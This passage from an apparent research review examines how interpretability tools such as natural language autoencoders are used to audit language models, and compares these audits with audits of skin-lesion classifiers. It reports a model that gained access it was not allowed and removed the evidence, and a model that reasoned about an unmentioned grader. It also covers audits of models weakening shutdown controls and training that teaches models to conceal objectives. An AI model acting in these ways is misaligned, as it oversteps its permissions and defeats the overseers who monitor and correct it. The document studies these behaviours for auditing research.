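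Later audits of Claude models also used NLAs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access it wasn't supposed to have and removed the evidence, and NLAs described this as an attempt to avoid detection. Without independent checks like those for the Russian answers, such descriptions are only leads.

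Not every developer's audit reports this kind of evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes alignment audits that place models in 16 scenarios and count how often they weaken a control over themselves, for instance by interfering with a shutdown. The test for evaluation awareness covers only the model's written reasoning and answers. In one scenario, several comparison models got a perfect score because they didn't notice that the shutdown would interrupt their task. Their scores reveal little about how they would respond to a shutdown they had noticed, just as testing a classifier only on photographs without rulers reveals little about how much it relies on rulers.

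### False claims in NLA descriptions

NLA descriptions often include false details. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby points in the text. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read. An auditor usually cares more about claims such as "the model is hiding something", for which no similar check exists.

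Reconstruction error is a weak guide to which claims are true. Removing a true claim from a description usually raised the error more than removing a false one, but the difference was unreliable for individual texts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions whether a good reconstruction score is evidence for any single claim. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that false claims increased during training in three families of open models, and proposes a different training objective that limits the increase. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

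### Behaviour that nobody planted

One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests closely resembles removing a ruler from a photograph. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. They then tested whether a judge could tell from an NLA description of the model's activation at the last square whether the square had influenced the answer.

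Results on most of the researchers' other tests improved as they refined the NLA, but results on this one did not, and training beyond the first 100 steps didn't help either. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square. An activation can encode the square's presence but not whether the answer depends on it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found the same difficulty with behaviours that arose naturally. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed code that produced random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. The code's two settings were named "max" and "min", but "max" wasn't the highest number it could return. When the researchers renamed the settings "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers.

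They collected thousands of such cases and asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. The predictor could read the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle. None of these tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. This held for two audited models and three families of predictor.

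The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of the NLA outputs included a statement that one caused the other. The predictor had to infer the causal link from the two appearing close together.

This is the strongest evidence that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. But every claim concerned an edit to the prompt, which the predictor could already read. White-box tools may help more when the cause is an objective that appears nowhere in the conversation, as in the Marks game.

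### Skin artifacts and hidden behaviours compared

The table sets out the main differences between the two kinds of audit.

| | Skin-lesion classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor looks for | A visible mark, such as a ruler | An abstract disposition, such as favouring one country |
| When it matters | When the mark is in the photograph | Often only with certain users, topics or tasks |
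| How to confirm it | Remove the mark and compare the scores | Change the prompt and compare many answers |
| What the auditor measures | A number | Text that a person or another model has to judge |
| Whether an audit can change the output | No, the same image always gets the same score | Yes, if the model responds differently to apparent tests |
| Whether training can hide it | Not usually a concern | Yes, training can stop the model from disclosing it |

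Lessons from skin-image audits may carry over to language models because auditors make the same mistakes in both settings, and the mistakes are easier to study in skin images. Auditors find a feature in a network's activations and conclude too quickly that the output depends on it. In both settings, a simple method often does as well as an elaborate one, as document search did in the Marks game and plain correlation did in the tests of Visual Concept Ranking. Planted targets are also probably easier to find than natural ones in both. For language models, Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow task changes a small part of its internals in ways that are easy to read.

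The first argument against transfer from skin-lesion audits to language models is that nobody can list every situation in which a language model might behave differently, so an auditor may never trigger the hidden behaviour. A ruler is either in a photograph or not, and an auditor can paste one into every test image. For example, the model that praised only Anthropic researchers would pass any audit in which no user claimed to be one.

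The methods also differ. An NLA depends on a language model's ability to put its own activations into words, and a melanoma classifier has no such ability. So the fact that attribution maps failed on planted hospital tags is little reason to expect NLAs to fail. Similarly, a concept test that works well for rulers may not work for loyalty to a country, because there is no obvious set of examples with and without that loyalty.

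Concealment is the hardest difference to assess because skin-lesion classifiers provide no evidence about it. It could make white-box tools more valuable for language models, since training a model not to mention an objective may leave the objective in its activations. The NLA results on the Marks model fit this idea, but the AuditBench results don't, because white-box tools that helped modestly on some models became a slight hindrance after stronger concealment training. However, AuditBench didn't include NLAs, and its agent often failed to use good evidence, so the information may still have been in the activations.
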